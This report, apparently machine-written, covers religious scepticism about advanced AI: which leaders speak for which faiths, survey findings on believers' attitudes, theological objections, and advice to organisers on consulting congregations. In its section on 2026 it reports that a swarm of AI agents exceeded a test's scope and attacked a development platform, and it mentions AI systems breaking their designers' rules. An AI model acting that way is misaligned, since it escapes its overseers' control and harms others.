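# Religious scepticism about advanced AI and how to work with sceptical faith communities

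## What is in dispute and who speaks for religious communities

Religious scepticism about advanced AI is doubt among clergy, religious scholars and ordinary believers that the most powerful AI systems will turn out well for humanity. The sceptics include Catholic bishops, Baptist pastors and Buddhist philosophers, and their objections differ. The disagreement matters for AI governance (the laws, company rules, standards and public decisions that steer how people build and use AI) because religious bodies have begun to lobby over it.

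Advanced AI means the most capable systems that exist today and the stronger ones that developers hope or fear will follow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, which is one reason people can argue about whether it already exists. This report uses the term broadly, for a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A system that pursued a badly chosen aim and resisted interruption would be enough to cause this, even without malice.

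AI companies promise large benefits in return for these risks. In a Wall Street Journal column that Mint carried in autumn 2026, Tim Higgins listed the hopes as cures for cancers, scientific discoveries and "sustainable abundance", which means production so cheap that material want largely ends. He listed the risks as rogue AI hacks, job losses and confusion about what work is for.

### Three different doubts

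Religious believers may be sceptical of advanced AI for any of three reasons. Those who doubt the goal think the promised future would be bad or wrong even if it arrived. Those who doubt the makers think the people and companies building AI will not deliver its benefits fairly or safely. Those who doubt the forecasts do not believe that AGI, abundance or extinction will come as predicted.

In an invented case, three members of one congregation hear a speaker promise that within ten years AI will cure dementia and take over most of the care of old people. Ruth, a retired nurse, would love to see this and thinks it likely, but she expects the company to cut corners and then set a price for the cure that only the rich can afford. Daniel objects to a world in which children hand their parents over to machines, because he thinks looking after the old is part of what makes people good. He does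 not object to the company or dispute the timetable. Esther would welcome the cure and thinks the engineers are honest, but she does not believe the ten-year timetable.

An answer that satisfied one of them would do little for the other two. Ruth wants to know about ownership, prices, liability and inspection. A speaker who shows her charts of AI progress will worry her more, because she fears fast progress in the wrong hands. Daniel wants to talk about what a good life is, and he would still object if regulators made every robotic care home perfectly safe. A useful conversation with Esther would cover what AI systems can do this year that they could not do last year, and what evidence would change her mind.

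People can doubt predictions of human extinction from AI and still take smaller risks very seriously. For *AI takeover*, published in Evangelicals Now on 15 September 2026, Milla Ling-Davies asked several Christians in science and ministry about such predictions. Gavin Merrifield, general secretary of the group Christians in Science, said he was "a little cynical" about AI companies that had become cautious just as their investments looked shaky. His distrust of the companies also leads him to discount their warnings, though he granted that AI "potentially endangers much". John Wyatt, a research scientist, found talk of extinction overblown but had little doubt that AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems.

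David Watts, a biophysicist, called the inevitability of superintelligence a myth that rests on a materialist worldview. His doubt sounds like Esther's, but a new test result would probably not change it, because it depends on a philosophical premise about what human beings are. David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, and Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, both cited the Tower of Babel, the Genesis story of people who try to build a tower to heaven. Jackson saw the tower as an overreach comparable to what is happening with AI, a view closer to doubt about the goal.

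An organiser could also easily misjudge from a sermon whether a pastor would support a pause in AI development. Higgins went to hear Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, who told his congregation that "AI wants to be God" and tied the technology to the end times in the Book of Revelation. But Hutchinson also hopes that AI will find cures, and he thinks the United States should not slow down and let China get ahead.

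### Who can speak for whom

Whether a religious leader speaks for anyone else depends on how the body in question works, and the differences are large.

The Catholic Church comes nearest to having a chain of command. The pope teaches the whole Church, and Catholics owe his teaching respectful assent even when he is not teaching infallibly. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI. An encyclical is a letter of authoritative teaching addressed to the Church and often to everyone. By 16 September the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) had set up a task force to carry out the encyclical's vision. Its chair, Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, said that Leo had "given the Church marching orders", according to Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*. Even in the Catholic Church, it matters who signed a document. Each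 bishop governs his own diocese, and the USCCB's *Joint Letter on Artificial Intelligence Principles and Priorities* (2025), sent to Congress, came from several bishops who hold chairmanships, not from the whole body of American bishops.

Southern Baptist churches, by contrast, govern themselves and send representatives, called messengers, to an annual meeting that votes on resolutions. The Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolutions* defines a resolution as "an expression of opinion or concern", unlike a motion, which calls for action. The Convention does not use resolutions even to direct its own agencies. The Alabama Baptist State Board of Missions' *Four Key Facts about Resolutions Adopted by Convention Meetings* says that a resolution expresses the views only of the messengers present and cannot govern any local church. The Kentucky Baptist Convention adds that a resolution does not bind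 later conventions or any individual Southern Baptist. Messengers affirmed the underlying principle, that no outside body can coerce a local congregation, in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolution on the Autonomy of Baptist Churches*.

Resolutions are still worth reading as good evidence of what the people at a meeting would agree to, though they are much weaker evidence about the churches that sent them. David Sons, the pastor who chaired the resolutions committee in 2023, told messengers that the best ones "state Southern Baptist opinion and not shape" it, as The Pathway (2023) reported. That year the messengers called for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* described this as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denominational body. Alabama Baptists followed at their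 state meeting on 17 and 18 November 2026. According to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026), they treated AI as a tool under Christ's lordship and warned against deception, job loss and reliance on chatbots. Within a week, Yaffee's *‘No machine bears the image of God’* (2026) appeared under a headline in which Alabama Baptists "lay down the law on AI", but no Baptist convention can make binding rules for churches.

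The National Association of Evangelicals (NAE) brings together American denominations, churches and ministries but governs none of them, and the Southern Baptist Convention is not a member. Its president, Walter Kim, is its most visible voice on AI. He took part in a Vatican summit where, the NAE reported, participants signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a declaration of shared principles. He also attended a later meeting, described in the NAE's *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*, where leaders of several faiths reaffirmed a joint statement. The NAE also takes positions by motion, as it did on foreign aid, according to Christian Daily's *US evangelical body calls for compassion and aid to help refugees*. Kim's name on a declaration therefore has the authority of his office, but it does not establish what evangelical pastors think.

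Muslim scholars usually give their views through a fatwa, a legal opinion that a qualified scholar, or mufti, issues in reply to a question. A fatwa binds only those who choose to follow that scholar, unless a state or court gives it legal force, and another mufti may answer differently. Sunni Muslims have no single leader who could settle such disagreements. Most Twelver Shia Muslims follow a senior jurist, a marja, and treat his rulings as binding, so many people across several countries may follow a single ruling.

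Rabbinic rulings also begin with a question. A rabbi's answer binds the person who asked and the community that accepts the rabbi's authority, and its influence beyond them depends on the rabbi's reputation for learning. Reform Judaism, however, treats such answers as advice, while Orthodox Jews regard Jewish law as binding and look to recognised authorities to interpret it.

Hinduism and Buddhism each have many authorities, none of whom speaks for the whole tradition. A Hindu teacher may speak for a lineage or a movement, while a temple trust speaks only for its temple. The Dalai Lama has immense standing among Tibetan Buddhists but no formal authority over monks in Thailand, who answer to their own national council.

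Outreach planners will therefore often do better to approach the people a community already listens to than the most famous name. A bishop can put AI on a diocese's agenda, but Baptist pastors have to be approached one at a time, and a Muslim or Jewish community will want to hear from the scholar it already consults. *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, shows some of the options. FLI met Nigerian leaders through two umbrella bodies, the Christian Council of Nigeria and the Muslim Jama'atu Nasril Islam. In India it worked with one Hindu movement, the All World Gayatri Parivar, which cannot speak for other Hindus. It also published essays by individual Muslim, Jewish, Hindu and Buddhist thinkers, who represent only themselves.

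Before counting a signature, an organiser could ask who authorised the signatory to sign and what happens if members disagree. Some signatories volunteer this information. One drafter of a 2019 evangelical statement on AI later wrote for the ERLC, the Southern Baptists' public policy agency, that the group was "not claiming to speak for all evangelicals". Such a signature is useful as an argument from informed people, but it does not measure opinion among ordinary churchgoers.

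### The 84% figure

Advocates of religious involvement often begin by citing how many people are religious. FLI says, without naming a source, that about 84% of the world's population "believes in or subscribes to" a traditional religion. The figure almost certainly comes from Pew Research Center's *The Global Religious Landscape*, a 2012 demographic study that counted 5.8 billion religiously affiliated people in a 2010 world population of 6.9 billion.

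The 84% figure is out of date. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) puts the share of the world's population with a religious affiliation at 75.8% in 2020, down about one percentage point from a revised 76.7% in 2010. The rest of the gap between 84% and 75.8% comes from a change of method, mostly in China, as Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why we revised our estimates for 2010*. Some readers have mistaken the gap for a collapse of faith, including Weldon (2025), who wrote in *How the global religious landscape changed from 2010 to 2020* that affiliation had dropped from 84% to 75.8%. In China, Pew had earlier mixed questions about identity, belief and practice, and had classed 52% of people as unaffiliated. It now uses one question about religious identity, as it does elsewhere, which puts the unaffiliated share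 in 2010 at 87%. The Chinese word in the question, *zongjiao*, suggests organised religion, so people who make offerings to deities may well answer that they have no religion.

Religious affiliation is a weak guide to belief. Pew Research Center counts as Christian anyone who identifies as Christian, whether or not they attend worship or hold orthodox beliefs. It counts as unaffiliated anyone who claims no religion, including people who pray. In the surveys behind the 2012 study, 68% of unaffiliated adults in the United States believed in God or a higher power, as did 30% in France and 7% in China. The data support the claim that about three-quarters of people identify with a religion, but no claim about what those people want from AI.

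### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, went beyond the scope of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In early September a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade.

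On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement of AI capabilities. Angelus News reported his argument that AI was increasingly able to build its own successors, and that a more capable swarm, as poorly aligned with human values as the one in July, could have done catastrophic damage. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed a slowdown, according to Evangelicals Now, and in Britain 70 MPs and peers urged the prime minister to seek an international ban on developing superintelligence.

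President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" on 14 September. Two days later, more than a dozen Catholic bishops went to Capitol Hill to ask members of Congress for AI safety rules and laws to protect children online. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) had held a summit on AI in August, and the NAE issued a policy statement that autumn. Hutchinson told Higgins that he had preached on AI in Orangeburg because his congregation of about 150 kept asking him about it. He said that in roughly 50 years of ministry he had heard no greater anxiety about anything, including wars and the economy.

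## Finding out what clergy and believers think

A good place to start is *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Lifeway Research, the research arm of the Southern Baptists' publishing house. Between 2 and 7 September 2025, Lifeway surveyed an online panel about AI, made up of 1,200 Americans who identify as Protestant or non-denominational and attend services at least once a month. Of these, 61% agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", 28% disagreed and 11% were not sure, with a margin of error of ±3.2 percentage points.

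The 61% is easy to overinterpret. The statement was about Christianity, not humanity, so a churchgoer who dreads machine-written sermons and one who fears human extinction would both agree with it. Only 30% agreed strongly. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, so asking respondents to choose between concern and its opposite might have produced a lower figure.

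Concern varied among Protestants too. Lifeway classes people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agree with four statements, including that the Bible is the highest authority for what they believe. In this group, 67% were concerned, compared with 55% of the rest. Among Baptists 62% were concerned, compared with 48% of Methodists. These groups are smaller than the full sample, so their margins of error are wider.

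Churchgoers split almost evenly on whether a pastor may use AI to help prepare sermons, with 44% seeing nothing wrong with it and 43% disagreeing. They were also divided on whether they would value a sermon applying biblical principles to AI, with 42% in favour and 43% against. Just over half of those aged 30 to 49 would value one, compared with a third of those aged 65 or over. At least 19% of churchgoers must be concerned about AI without saying that they would value a sermon about it.

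Lifeway also telephoned 1,003 Protestant pastors that month, according to Christianity Daily. Christianity Today (2026) reported that their use of AI differed by denomination and that many doubted its reliability.

### Believers who already trust or use AI

Many American Christians say they would trust AI with personal questions. Barna Group, a Christian polling firm, surveyed 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later, in partnership with Gloo, which sells technology to churches. Christianity Daily reported that 48% of practising Christians said they trust AI to help them grow spiritually. 660 AM The Answer's *Christians Are Turning to Artificial Intelligence for Spiritual Guidance, Survey Finds* adds that 54% would "completely or somewhat" trust its advice on having a sense of meaning or purpose, though people who trust it somewhat may still check what it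 tells them.

The American Bible Society had found more doubt a year and a half earlier. In its research, 68% of Americans did not think AI could help them with their spiritual practices, according to Christianity Today's *AI Preachers and Teachers?* (2024). The two results can't be read as a trend, because the questions differ and the Bible Society's figure covers Americans in general, while Barna's covers practising Christians.

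Religious people may also consult chatbots more than other people. In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September. Participants rated how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). Those who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The link held after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in how often people sought advice.

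Zheng and colleagues think more religious people consult chatbots mainly because they tend to ask for advice in general. Their more religious participants also sought more moral guidance from 13 other sources unrelated to AI or religion, and this habit statistically accounted for most of the link. Seeing chatbots as moral authorities explained a smaller part. Because the researchers measured everything at one time, they cannot show that religious practice causes people to consult chatbots.

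### Religion and worry about AI

Studies of how people feel about AI more often find that religious people are warier. *Religiosity and Attitudes towards Robots*, a global survey of 1,263 people, found that more religious people had more negative attitudes to robots. *God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two newer surveys in which higher religiosity also went with more negative attitudes. One measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and the other measured whether 411 religious Americans saw AI as a threat. The researchers also examined possible reasons, including an aversion to "playing God" and the belief that God created human beings in his image.

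People who worry about AI do not necessarily want to stop it. For *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen asked 1,330 US adults in May 2024 how concerned they were about eight prospects, including faked election material, robot carers for the elderly and conscious robots. Religiosity and concern were both measured on scales from 1 to 7. Each additional point of religiosity was associated with 0.08 points more concern, after adjusting for factors such as gender, education and trust in science. The most religious people would therefore score about half a point higher than the least religious. But religiosity made no detectable difference to support for further AI development. Experience with a tool such as ChatGPT was a much better predictor of support.

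Research on students in Poland has produced mixed results. Palm and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Polish university students in which strong believers seemed more prone to fear AI. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate, slightly positive feelings about AI, while non-believers had the most intense feelings. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students*, which covers Poland and the United Kingdom, reports research in which more religious people were more willing to trust AI.

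Some of these results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. A parishioner can ask a chatbot for advice every week, feel anxious about where the technology is going, and have no view on whether governments should slow it down. Anyone who cites a study as proof that believers are "for" or "against" AI should check whether it measured use, trust, fear or support for a policy.

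### The dispute over thinking about God

Surveys cannot easily show whether religion itself changes how people respond to AI, because religious and non-religious people differ in many other ways. Experimenters can prompt some participants to think about God and compare them with the others, though they cannot assign people to a faith. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, did this in eight experiments with 2,462 participants. They preregistered the experiments, putting their plans on record before collecting data.

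Participants considered recommendations on matters such as food, entertainment, mutual funds and dental procedures. Those with God in mind were more willing to consider an AI system's recommendation and relied less on human advisers. Karataş and Cutright proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that human beings make mistakes. They also cited data from 21 countries on the use of robo-advisers (automated investment services). Those data fit the claim but cannot prove it, because they compare people who may differ in other ways.

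In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) reran all five online experiments, following the original procedures closely, and found no effect statistically distinguishable from zero. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the experiments. A correlation of 0.03 accounts for about a tenth of 1% of the variation between people.

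Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why their results differed. Karataş and Cutright (2024) proposed in *Reply to Moore et al* that the effect depends on whether participants follow the instructions and on how they already feel about AI. That may be right, but an effect limited to some people would be narrower than the one they first announced. It would be a mistake to plan outreach on the assumption that reminding an audience of God will make it more receptive to AI. The experiments also tested responses to everyday recommendations, not views on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

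### Interviews in Britain and Saudi Arabia

Interviews are better than questionnaires at bringing out people's reasons. For *Resilience, Religion and Robots* (2026), Fenton and Shannahan of Coventry University interviewed 28 religious leaders in the United Kingdom for about an hour each. They found the leaders through professional contacts, online searches and representative bodies such as the Muslim Council of Britain and the Sikh Federation UK. Most of the leaders were Christian, and the others were Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, Jewish or Sikh. Each researcher coded the transcripts independently before the two compared their results.

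Many of the leaders accepted AI for minutes, letters and graphic design but were uneasy about using it for prayers and sermons. Almost all did not trust large technology companies to put the public ahead of profit, and almost all insisted that nobody should regard AI as conscious or human. In Asia Times, Fenton and Shannahan quote a rabbi who said that a bot "cannot hold somebody's hand when they're at the end of their life", which is close to Daniel's objection to robotic care in the invented congregation. They also quote a rabbi who said that the people who write the code design it for profit and not for social cohesion, which is closer to Ruth's objection.

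The study is much better evidence about informed leaders than about ordinary believers. Fenton and Shannahan generally sought out people with some background knowledge of AI, and they acknowledge that their sample knew more than most religious people. Their "leaders" included a Catholic bishop, university chaplains, policy advisers and a rabbi in training. The researchers concentrated on present uses of AI, so we can learn little from the interviews about attitudes to superintelligence. One of their research questions was how AI would affect pastoral work "in light of its potential to disrupt millions of jobs", a wording that already contains a prediction.

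A Saudi study shows how worries can differ in a Muslim society. For *Culturally Situated AI Safety for Youth*, Alzahrani and Sharma (2026) interviewed eight children aged 7 to 17, 13 parents and 10 teachers, all in Arabic. They also analysed 736 Reddit posts and 1,262 X posts collected between April and June 2025.

Parents and teachers worried that chatbots would displace them as religious guides. One parent allowed children to look up religious questions on Google, because the confusing list of links sent them back to an adult, but not to ask ChatGPT. A teacher feared that children would ask a chatbot whether God exists before they had a firm religious grounding. Social media users complained that ChatGPT had altered a verse of the Qur'an and had said that Muslims may drink water during the Ramadan fast. These complaints show what worries people, but measuring how often such errors occur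 would require systematic tests of chatbots. Alzahrani and Sharma also warn that a flat ban on asking AI about faith could push children to ask elsewhere without supervision.

The researchers recruited participants by word of mouth and through personal contacts, and accepted only people who already used generative AI. The interviews therefore leave out Saudis who reject the technology altogether, who may be the most sceptical. The researchers interviewed the first child together with a parent, at the parent's request, and noticed that the child's answers mirrored the parent's. They interviewed the other children separately.

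### What the surveys leave out

Most of this research concerns chatbots, sermons and advice. None of the questions quoted above mentions superintelligence or loss of control. The surveys also predate the papal encyclical of May 2026 and the attack by OpenAI's agents that July, so opinion may have changed.

Most of the people in the surveys are also American and Christian. Each of Zheng and colleagues' two samples included about 200 Christians but only four Muslims and four Jews. Such a survey can support some conclusions about Americans in general, but no useful ones about American Muslims.

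Ordinary national polls have the same problem with small minorities. If a pollster interviews 1,000 randomly chosen adults in a country where 2% of people are Muslim, about 20 of those interviewed will be Muslim. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people who give a certain answer and n is the number of people asked. If half of the 20 Muslims say that AI worries them, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/20), or about 22 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. The margin for the full sample would be about 3 points.

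To reduce the margin of error for Muslims to 5 percentage points, the pollster would need to interview about 385 of them, which would take more than 19,000 interviews if people were chosen at random. Deliberately interviewing extra Muslims, called oversampling, is cheaper. Recruiting through mosques costs even less, but it misses Muslims who rarely attend.

Leaders and members may also disagree, which an organiser cannot find out by interviewing only leaders. Lifeway and Barna both surveyed pastors separately from other people, so an organiser can compare the two groups' answers if the questions match. An organiser who has heard only from clergy should present the results as the views of clergy.

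### Asking a local community

An organiser who wants to know what one community thinks will usually have to ask it. In a congregation of 150, the organiser can give everyone a short questionnaire rather than survey a sample. Only the keenest people may return it, so the organiser should report how many did not reply and follow up with missing groups, such as the young or the housebound. The answers should be anonymous, especially if the pastor's views are well known.

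The organiser can then hold a listening session to learn the reasons behind the answers. Members do most of the talking, and the organiser asks short questions without arguing. Groups of about eight give everyone time to speak. Clergy should have their own session, since members may echo a pastor much as the Saudi child echoed a parent. A useful opening question is "What comes to mind when you hear the words artificial intelligence?", because one person may be thinking of a chatbot and another of a weapon. At the end, the organiser can read the notes aloud and let people correct them.

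A neutral question offers answers on both sides and a "don't know" option. An organiser could ask whether people expect AI to do their faith more good than harm, more harm than good, or about as much of each, rather than whether they are concerned about its influence. The organiser can show a draft to one enthusiast and one sceptic, and rewrite the question if either can guess which answer the organiser hopes for. Repeating Lifeway's statement word for word would allow a comparison with its 61%, but the local figure would have the same slant.

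Each of the three doubts needs its own question. The table shows how Ruth, Daniel and Esther might answer questions about the care of old people.

| Doubt | Question | Ruth | Daniel | Esther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | If AI could do most of the work of caring for old people, safely and at a price everyone could afford, would that be good or bad? | Good | Bad | Good |
| The makers | How much do you trust or distrust the companies building AI to put safety before profit? | Distrusts them | No particular distrust | Trusts them |
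| The forecasts | How likely or unlikely is it that AI will be able to do this work within ten years? | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |

A single question about concern would probably have put Ruth and Daniel in the same group. The question about the goal assumes that the care is safe and affordable, so that people who distrust the companies can set that distrust aside. Some will still answer from distrust, but a follow-up question ("What would be bad about it?") will usually reveal this. Forecasts of AGI, abundance and extinction also need separate questions, because a person may accept one and dismiss the others.

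Questions about policy should also be separate. Joseph Hutchinson's sermon in Orangeburg was a poor guide to his view of a slowdown. A community that is deeply worried about AI may still be divided over a pause, which an organiser can learn only by asking.

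## Identifying the objection: religious arguments about the goal

Daniel thinks machine care for the old would be bad even if it were safe and cheap, and people may hold that view for any of several religious reasons. An organiser needs to know which reason someone has, because believers who agree that the promised future is bad may want very different things done about it, such as a human being at every bedside or a ban on superintelligence.

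Promises of safety do little to answer these objections. Meghan Sullivan, a Catholic philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Deseret News (2026) that many Christians see safety and transparency as a "moral floor", necessary but well short of a picture of a good life.

Most of the arguments below count against AI that takes over what people do for themselves and each other. Some are strong only against superintelligence, and few count against all AI.

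### Human dignity and the image of God

The image of God is the Jewish and Christian teaching, from the first chapter of Genesis, that God made every human being in his likeness and so gave each a dignity that does not depend on ability. Critics of AI who draw on this teaching predict that if machines do most of what people now do, societies will start to value people by comparing them with machines, and most people will fare poorly in the comparison. The critics conclude that such a future would be wrong because people would be denying each other a dignity they still had.

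In The Believe Journal's *The Church Always Adopts New Tech. What's Different About AI?*, the leader of the Palau evangelistic ministry states the religious premise that human value comes from having a loving creator, not from efficiency or productivity. The fear about work appears in *Should the Church talk about artificial intelligence?* (Major-Campbell, 2026), which quotes the Anglican bishop Steven Croft telling the Church of England's Synod that work is central to human flourishing and more than a means to earn a wage.

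The religious premise is not by itself a reason to fear a clever machine. If people's worth does not come from their ability, a more able machine cannot take it away. The argument therefore depends on the prediction, which might be wrong.

Superintelligence poses a harder problem for believers who locate the image of God in intelligence. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, describes the gift of intelligence as an essential aspect of humans' creation in God's image. This could suggest that a superintelligent machine would outrank people, but Catholic writers avoid that conclusion by defining intelligence as more than problem-solving. Sullivan (2026) writes in *Dignity vs. consciousness* that human minds also grasp truth, goodness and beauty. *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, an essay in Transformer, similarly treats wisdom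 and moral reasoning as qualities of the soul.

*Answering Divine Love* takes up the same problem in Islam. Premodern Sunni commentators distinguished humans from angels by human knowledge and stewardship, and the paper argues that superintelligence would remove both distinctions. It proposes the human capacity to respond to God's love as a sturdier distinction, drawing on the medieval thinker Ibn al-ʿArabī.

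This argument is mainly an objection to AI that replaces people. Those who hold it could welcome software that helps a doctor read scans. They would probably want assurance that people who lose their jobs will keep their standing and have something worthwhile to do, and a guaranteed income alone would not satisfy Croft.

### Idolatry and the Tower of Babel

Jews, Christians and Muslims hold that worship and final trust belong to God alone, and that giving them to something people have made is idolatry. Some believers think that people are starting to treat AI this way, or that its builders want them to. If they are right, a society organised around such trust in AI would be wrong however comfortable it was.

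Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, makes this case through the Qur'an's account of the golden calf. A man called al-Samiri persuades the people of Moses to melt down their gold and cast a calf, which seems to make a lowing sound, and they worship it. In *The Future and the Artificial*, Chaudhary (2024) compares the gold to the art and writing that companies turn into training data, and the lowing to the fluent speech of chatbots. In *Religion And Rogue AI*, the blogger religionprof (2026) worries more about people treating their own creations as divine than about a sentient machine rebelling.

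People without religious beliefs can share this worry. In Harvard Gazette's *It may be neither higher nor intelligence*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein cites Sam Altman's description of OpenAI's product as "magic intelligence in the sky" and a former Google executive's church for worshipping AI. These examples involve a few prominent people in the industry and are very limited evidence about ordinary users.

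Idolatry depends on how people regard a thing, so the charge cannot rule out a technology. Even Crawford Media Group's *The Divine AI*, which calls it satanic to attempt to replace God with an artificial version, accepts that Christians use AI. A pastor with this worry might be content if chatbots stopped posing as Jesus and referred people with spiritual troubles to a human. Superintelligence is a harder case, especially if its builders expect people to defer to it on everything. According to the Future of Life Institute, its president, Max Tegmark, urged the Catholic Church in October 2024 to draw a clear line between helpful AI tools and the pursuit of a "digital god" that people could not control.

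People who apply the story of Babel to AI hold that God has set limits on what people should attempt, that those who exceed them out of pride bring ruin on themselves, and that building superintelligence would exceed them. *AI won't turn us away from God*, an essay in Kenya's The Standard, warns that superintelligence without an ethical compass risks becoming a new Tower of Babel. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel said in October 2026 that AI had revived an ancient urge "to play God", according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. He also linked reports of AI systems breaking their designers' rules to the biblical account of human disobedience. In *AI*, the Catholic columnist Elizabeth Scalia recalls the false promise in Eden that people would be "like God". She thinks AI's makers repeat the mistake when they make something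 they do not fully understand and then call it good.

It is hard to say where overreach begins. Samuel himself holds that making tools has been part of God's design for humanity since creation. John Dyer, a theologian at Dallas Theological Seminary, offers some help in his Future of Life Institute essay *AI and the Protestant Vision of Spirituality, Work, and Technology* (2026). He starts from a law in Deuteronomy that anyone who builds a house must put a parapet, or low wall, around the flat roof so that nobody falls off. His "AI parapets" include models that decline harmful requests, safety testing before release and strong laws to protect the most vulnerable. He adds that being able to build higher does not oblige anyone to do so, especially when usefulness and safety cannot be balanced.

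A believer who cites Babel could accept Dyer's parapets for ordinary AI and still oppose superintelligence. But safeguards will not persuade someone who thinks making an artificial mind is itself sinful.

### Souls and consciousness

Samuel also argued that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are, because it is a machine that processes information. This follows only if human consciousness is more than information processing. Scalia, responding to news that religious scholars had met Anthropic, makes a religious version of that claim, that human beings have a spirit from God which nobody can put into machinery. *The engineer of human souls in the age of AI*, a Hindustan Times column, draws on Indian spiritual traditions for a similar view, that each person has a deeper self which cannot be copied or manufactured.

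So far this is a claim about what machines are, and it does not show that a future with AI would be bad. The columnist then argues that a culture that reduces human beings to data may end up giving data the dignity it once reserved for the human spirit. One could also argue that people would waste their affection on things that cannot return it. Either argument would count against artificial companions and any plan to let digital minds replace humanity, but not against a system that designs drugs.

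The argument also gives no reassurance about safety, because people could lose control of a system that has no inner life.

Christians disagree about machine consciousness. We Over Me's *Can AI be conscious and therefore have moral standing?* says that AI will never be conscious or have a conscience, which it describes as working together with the Holy Spirit. It also describes a conversation with John Pittard of Yale Divinity School, who thinks Christians are too quick to dismiss the possibility of conscious machines. Pittard's main question is about moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. People will grow used to false relationships if they grant this status to machines that feel nothing, but they may wrong machines that do feel if they treat them as mere utilities.

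In 1950, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, pointed out another difficulty. If God is all-powerful and gives souls, it is unclear why God could not give one to a machine. A believer can reply that God could but has given no sign of doing so, though that is a weaker claim than that it can never happen.

A more capable chatbot is unlikely to change the mind of someone whose reasons are philosophical. An organiser can leave the question open and ask what rules would make sense if Samuel is right. Samuel might, for example, support a ban on products that claim to have feelings.

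### Effort, limits and suffering

Many believers think that some good things exist only because people struggle or accept limits. People learn patience, for example, only by having to wait. If advanced AI removed the need to struggle, it would remove these goods too, and life could become worse even as it became easier.

On a podcast from The Gospel Coalition, the Christian ethicist Autumn Ridenour applied this thinking to grief. She discussed a "Granny-Bot", a chatbot that a family could make from a dead relative's writings and recordings. It may appeal to the bereaved, but it risks replacing mourning and memory with an imitation of the dead person's presence. Ridenour thinks the digital age tempts people to resist human limits.

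Taken too far, this argument would condemn painkillers, which few religious communities that run hospitals would accept. It works much better for activities in which the effort is part of the purpose. A pilgrim could let a machine carry her luggage, but she would still have to make the pilgrimage herself. Daniel sees caring for the old in the same way. He might welcome a robot that lifted his frail father out of bed, but object to one that let him stop visiting.

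Matthew Ichihashi Potts, a Christian minister and professor at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that people will have to reckon with illness and death whatever AI can tell them. He thinks religion helps people come to terms with being vulnerable and finite, and he doubts that a more powerful AI could do the same. He is not calling suffering good, so he could welcome any number of cures.

### Attention and effortless satisfaction

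Peter Hershock, a Buddhist philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, has a related concern about ease. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI* (Hershock, 2025), he explains karma as people's values and intentions and the ways they enact them. In his account, karma determines what people experience. People can change their karma, but they must first train their attention, which takes effort. Without freedom of attention, they have no freedom of intention and cannot tell choice from compulsion. Commercial AI systems capture attention, learn what people crave and reinforce those cravings. Hershock therefore thinks that a future of "nearly effortless satisfaction" could leave people less free even as they got everything they asked for.

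More options do not solve this problem. An essay in Buddhistdoor Global accepts that AI is greatly expanding people's freedom of choice, but warns that it may endanger freedom of attention. Someone with endless programmes to choose from may still be unable to stop watching. *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention* (Fortney, 2025) uses texts from the Theravāda and Mahāyāna Buddhist traditions to argue that people have more than a right to direct their attention as they wish.

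Hershock's objection would still apply if AI safety succeeded technically. Engineers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do what its designers and users want. He points out that people want conflicting things, and that a system that served those wants perfectly would amplify the conflicts. He calls this the "alignment predicament".

One could object that novels and card games also absorb people. Hershock would answer that AI is different because it actively predicts and shapes what each person wants. His essay supports this with reasoning rather than measurements, but researchers could test how a particular product affects its users' attention.

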